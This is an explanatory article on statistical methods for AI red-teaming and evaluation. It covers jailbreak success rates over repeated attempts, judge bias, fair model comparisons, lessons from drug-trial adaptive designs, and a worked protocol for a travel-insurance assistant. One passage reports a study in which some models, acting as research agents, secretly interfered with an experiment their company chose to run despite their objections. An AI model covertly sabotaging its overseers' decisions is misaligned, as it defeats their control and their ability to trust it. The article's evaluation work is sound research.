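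Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 2. When they made the model's answers more varied, the success rate for single attempts stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings, but the success rate over 49 attempts rose. This happened because the successes were spread across more requests, and a request with even a small chance of success on each attempt will usually succeed if repeated often enough.

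Other requests have almost no chance of succeeding, which slows the rise in the overall rate. Stanford AIMS Lab, describing work by Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), reports that once most requests have succeeded, the share that has not yet succeeded shrinks in proportion to *K*^−α, where *K* is the number of attempts and α is smaller when more requests have a near-zero chance. If α is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the remaining share. The lab suggests reporting how the chance of success varies between requests, since this determines the overall rate for any number of attempts.

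### When the judge treats targets differently

Even with equal attempts, a comparison can fail because the judge makes different mistakes on different targets. If the true success rate is *r*, and the judge flags a share *t* of the real successes and a share *f* of the harmless responses, the measured rate will average

*tr* + *f*(1 − *r*)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two targets both succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the successes and 16% of the harmless responses for one target, but 90% and 30% for the other. The distortion is worse when real successes are rare. If both true rates were 1%, the measured rates with the same judge would be about 17% and 31%.

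Judges do make this kind of mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive harmless way of responding for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. An evaluator can correct for such errors by having people check a sample of responses from each target to estimate *t* and *f*. The true rate is then (measured rate − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). For the target with a measured rate of 60%, this is 0.30/0.60, or 50%.

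The requests may also fail to test what the evaluator intends. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate AI companies' usage policies, and in some categories 80% to 94% of the plain requests succeeded on the first try. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities and found only one that OpenAI's policy clearly ruled out. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable, so answering those two doesn't make a model less safe.

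### Giving two targets a fair comparison

Giving both targets an equal budget removes the effect of extra attempts. The evaluator has to decide whether to equalise attempts or computation, because a target that writes long answers takes more computation per attempt. Even with an equal budget, a search developed on one family of models will probably find that family's faults more easily than another's.

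In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report on Anthropic's research blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in the same simulated workplace, with 20 runs each. Each model acted as a research agent at an AI company that wanted to go ahead with an experiment despite the agent's objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of its runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while the other ten models never did.

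Lynch and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking. They developed the scenario by trying it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may mean only that they hadn't found the version that would bring out the behaviour in it. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Opus 4.5 never interfered secretly either. They also consider 20 runs too few to rank models, because even when a model never shows the behaviour in 20 runs, the 95% interval for its true rate extends to 16%.

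Equal budgets do suit the narrower question of how likely a particular evaluator is to break each target with a given amount of effort. Each search then counts as one observation, however many attempts it contains, so the evaluator has to repeat the search from the beginning many times. For example, if two targets were equally easy to break, a difference at least as large as 14 successes in 20 searches against one and 6 in 20 against the other would occur less than 3% of the time.

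Another remedy is to run the tests found against each target on the other target. A test that an evaluator kept because a model failed it is unfair to that model. Suppose models A and B each consistently fail 30% of a large pool of questions, and their failures are independent. A fails all the questions that a search found against A, while B fails 30% of them. Likewise, B fails all the questions found against B, while A fails 30% of them. The evaluator should therefore compare B's failure rate on the questions found against A with A's failure rate on the questions found against B. Both rates are 30% here. If B failed 20% of the pool and A failed 40%, the rates would be 20% for B and 40% for A.

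Phang and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of unfairness in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 models, one at a time, to filter out easy test questions, and found that the rankings depended heavily on which model did the filtering. Filtering also tended to keep questions whose correct answers people disagreed about. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that adversarially built tests ensure current models do badly but obscure the abilities a benchmark should measure.

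Swapping tests also has weaknesses. If the search against B found only questions that nearly every model fails, A will fail most of them too and look worse than it is. Conversations are also hard to swap, because the auditor's fifth message to A responds to what A has just written and may not make sense as a reply to B. The evaluator can reuse the scenario, but the auditor has to write new messages for each target as the conversation unfolds.

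For most comparisons, the best choice is a fixed set of tests that both targets attempt the same number of times. The evaluator has to choose the tests without regard to how either target responds to them, and can take them from real use or from searches against other models. Only the tests on which the two targets' results differ affect the comparison. If target A alone fails 21 tests and target B alone fails 9, equally good targets would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

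A shared set may miss a weakness that only one target has, so the evaluator still needs to search each target separately and report those results the same way. Adaptive tests that place both targets on a common ability scale don't need a shared set.

### What drug regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) gives advice, which isn't legally binding, on trials that change as results come in. It applies four principles to any adaptive trial meant to show that a drug works.

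Before the trial starts, the investigators should specify how many times they will look at the data and when, what may change, which statistical methods they will use, and the exact rule for deciding on changes from the results. If they leave any of this open, there may be no valid way to correct the analysis afterwards.

An adaptive evaluation must also control the chance of a false conclusion. The FDA gives the example of a trial that compares a drug's effect in all patients and in a subgroup at the halfway point, then continues with whichever group shows the larger effect. If the final test reuses the first-half data without correction, ineffective drugs will pass too often.

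The same trial would also tend to exaggerate the drug's benefit, which conflicts with the principle that estimates should be reliable. The FDA wants investigators to reduce this bias where methods exist to do so, and otherwise to measure it and present the results with caution. It points out that the bias also affects any other outcome correlated with the main one.

The last principle is to protect the conduct of the trial, mainly by restricting access to interim results. Ideally, only independent experts see how the treatment groups compare while the trial is running. For instance, if doctors learn that the organisers have enlarged a trial, they may infer that the drug is doing worse than expected, and recruitment may suffer.

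Changes made without regard to which treatment each patient received are much safer, and usually have little or no effect on the rate of false conclusions. In a trial of Eliprodil, a drug for severe head injuries, the investigators pooled the outcomes of both groups to check their assumptions about how patients would fare. They then raised the number of patients from 400 to 450.

ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft international guideline from a council of drug regulators and industry bodies. Its principles are similar, but ICH also expects a drug's sponsor to justify adapting a trial meant to confirm earlier findings, and to keep the changes few and simple. It generally recommends statistical methods that stay valid when a committee departs from its planned rule, for example because the higher of two doses has raised an unexpected safety concern.

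ICH opened the draft for consultation in June 2025 and doesn't appear to have adopted it yet. The Swiss regulator's notice, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, reports the adoption of a different guideline and dates the next assembly to 17 and 18 November 2026. Industry groups have welcomed the draft, according to RAPS's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20*, though one commented that many of its considerations apply equally to non-adaptive trials.

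### Which of these rules suit AI evaluation

An evaluator who uses an e-process can depart from the planned number of tests and still control the risk of false conclusions. Reliable estimates are also possible, but an evaluator who improvises needs a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate.

An evaluator who improvises cannot meet the requirement for an exact rule, because nobody can write down beforehand what to try after every possible answer from a language model. ICH accepts that general principles for the changes may be enough in exploratory trials, because other trials will usually confirm the findings independently. An AI evaluation can combine free exploration and a confirmation stage in one study.

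Confirming a result is also much easier in AI evaluation than in drug trials. A new stage of a drug trial needs new patients and may take years, while an AI evaluator can often run new tests the same day. Evaluators therefore have less excuse for presenting exploratory results as established.

Restricting who sees the results needs more adjustment, because an improvising evaluator has to see the target's responses. The developer still shouldn't see the failures until testing is over, because it might start repairing them. The judge shouldn't know which target produced a response or which hypothesis it bears on. When comparing two models, an evaluator can also follow the Eliprodil investigators' example by having a colleague report only the failure rate for both models together, and using that rate to decide how many tests the comparison needs.

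Drug regulators also expect simulations when theory can't establish how often a design will produce misleading results. The FDA suggests that 100,000 simulated trials per scenario are usually enough, since this estimates the false-positive rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. An AI evaluator can simulate the confirmation stage this way, but can't simulate a human or language model improvising tests. The nearest equivalent is to plant flaws in a system and count how many the human or model finds.

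Official advice on evaluating AI can be much less specific about how to adapt tests. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends starting with a small sample to find early problems, then refining the tests and scaling up. This is an adaptive evaluation, but the guide doesn't discuss adaptive testing by name or explain whether results from the first sample should count towards the final score. Where no absolute standard exists, the guide suggests comparing a system with its earlier versions, with human performance or with similar systems. It also lists how to compare results across deployments as an open problem.

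### A protocol with invented numbers

All the numbers in this protocol are invented. A company has an assistant that answers customers' questions about travel insurance, and it keeps logs of real requests. It wants to test two claims:

- The assistant gives wrong advice on fewer than 2% of real requests.
- No describable kind of request that makes up at least 1% of use gets wrong advice more than 10% of the time.

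The company freezes one version of the assistant and clears its memory before each test. The company also writes down what counts as wrong advice, and experienced claims handlers check every answer that the automated judge flags. The budget for testing the real assistant is 1,000 attempts.

| Stage | Number of tests | What may adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal on 20 copies with planted flaws | Up to 600 per copy | The same things as in exploration and confirmation |
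| Random sample of real requests | 400 | Nothing |
| Exploration | Up to 300 | Topics, wording, hypotheses and when to stop |
| Confirmation | Up to 60 for each of five hypotheses | Only when to stop |

The rehearsal measures search power. Engineers plant a different flaw in each of 20 copies of the assistant. Each flaw makes the copy give wrong advice 30% of the time on one kind of request, which makes up 1% to 2% of use. The evaluator is a language model with no memory of the other copies. It gets the same instructions it would get for the real assistant, and it runs exploration and confirmation on each copy. If it confirms 14 of the 20 flaws, its search power for flaws of this size is about 70%, but with so few copies the true figure could be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

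By rehearsing first, the company can improve a weak search before using it on the real assistant. The improved search then needs another rehearsal with new flaws, because the engineers tuned it to the old ones. Rehearsing on the 20 copies can take 12,000 tests, which is 12 times the number budgeted for the assistant itself.

For the random sample, the company draws 400 requests from last month's logs and runs all of them, whatever the early results. It will accept the first claim if no more than three answers are wrong. If the true failure rate were 2%, the assistant would pass only about 4% of the time. The rule is demanding, because even an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would pass only 43% of the time.

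During exploration, the evaluator can look for weaknesses by any method. It can read the failures from the random sample for ideas, since that sample is complete and its result can no longer change. It can drop a topic, roll back a conversation or stop early, but it can't change the version of the assistant, the thresholds or the definition of wrong advice. At the end, it describes up to five suspected failure modes, precisely enough for someone else to pick out matching requests from the logs. A program then counts the matches among 10,000 logged requests and discards any description that covers less than 1% of them. This step uses none of the test budget, because the assistant doesn't answer any requests.

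For the confirmation stage, a colleague draws new matching requests at random from the logs. The evidence against a 90% success rate builds up at the same rates as in the sceptic's bet, and the company reports a failure mode when the evidence reaches 100. This limits the chance of a false report to at most 1% for each hypothesis and at most 5% across all five. A failure mode with a true rate of 30% will take about 30 tests on average to confirm. One with a true rate of 20% would take about 250, so this protocol will usually miss failure modes that are only moderately above the 10% limit.

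Some failures matter even if they form no pattern. If the assistant reveals one customer's details to another even once, the company will fix the fault and retest before release. Singapore AISI likewise advises evaluators to identify failures that are unacceptable however well the system performs overall.

The company logs every attempt, including abandoned branches and discarded drafts. Each entry gives the response, the judge's verdict, the version of the assistant and the time. The log also records when the evaluator wrote down each hypothesis, so readers can check that it came before the confirmation tests. Other researchers can use this detail too. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing records weren't enough for their analysis.

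The team might find a problem that the plan didn't anticipate. For example, halfway through confirmation, it might notice that the judge has been marking accurate quotations from the insurance policy as wrong advice. The FDA strongly discourages drug companies from making unplanned changes in response to interim comparisons without consulting it first. The insurance company can correct the judge and repeat the whole confirmation stage on new requests. The old results stay in the log, so readers can see whether the company restarted only when the results were going badly.

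### What each result would justify

Suppose three of the 400 random requests get wrong advice. The estimated failure rate is 0.75%, with an upper limit of 1.9%, so the company can accept the first claim. The result applies to requests like last month's, not to requests from people trying to trick the assistant.

Exploration produces 41 failures in 300 attempts, or 14%. The company should publish this figure only as part of the record of the search, not as a failure rate.

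One of the five hypotheses covers too small a share of use, so the company takes only the other four to confirmation. One of these is that the assistant gives wrong advice on claims involving two currencies. The evidence for it reaches 118 after 8 failures in 24 tests, so the second claim is false, even though the first holds. A failure rate estimated from those 24 tests would probably be too high, so the company also runs the other 36. The assistant fails 9 of these 36, a rate of 25%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 42%.

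Another hypothesis finishes with 13 failures in 60 tests and evidence of 12. This result would have been significant in an ordinary test of that hypothesis alone, but the evidence is well below the threshold of 100. The company can report a suspicion, and can later add evidence from new requests if it keeps the same threshold. The last two hypotheses end with evidence close to zero.

| Possible result | What the company can conclude | What remains unknown |
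|---|---|---|
| Claims handlers confirm one failure from the exploration | The assistant can give wrong advice on that request | How often it does so, and on what other requests |
| Evidence for a failure mode reaches 100 | The assistant fails more than 10% of the time on that kind of request | Whether it has other failure modes |
| Evidence is still below 100 after 60 tests | Nothing definite about that kind of request | Whether the suspicion is correct |
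| No hypothesis reaches 100 | A search that finds about 70% of planted flaws of this size has confirmed none | Whether there are milder flaws, or kinds that nobody planted |
| Up to 3 failures in the random sample | The failure rate in ordinary use is below 2% | How the assistant handles new kinds of request or deliberate attacks |
| 4 to 13 failures in the random sample | Nothing definite about the 2% limit | Which side of the limit the true rate is on |
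| 14 or more failures in the random sample | The failure rate in ordinary use is above 2% | Which kinds of request are responsible |

Suppose someone had initially thought a flaw of this size was 50% likely. If no hypothesis had reached 100, they should have lowered that probability to 23%. The rehearsal measured search power only roughly, so the right figure could be anywhere from 11% to 35%, even assuming that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones.

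After repairing the currency problem, the company can test whether the new version is better by giving both versions the same 60 new two-currency requests. If the old version fails 15 and the new one fails 4, with 3 of the failures in common, then 12 requests fail only on the old version and one fails only on the new. Equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.3% of the time, so the repair has almost certainly helped. But the company chose to test two-currency requests because the old version did badly on them, so it can't present the result as a fair overall comparison.

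For an overall comparison, both versions need to answer the same random requests, and 400 will seldom be enough. Suppose six requests fail only on the old version and two fail only on the new one. Two equally good versions would show a difference at least that large 29% of the time. The new version also needs its own search, because the repair may have caused failures of a kind that neither set of requests contains.
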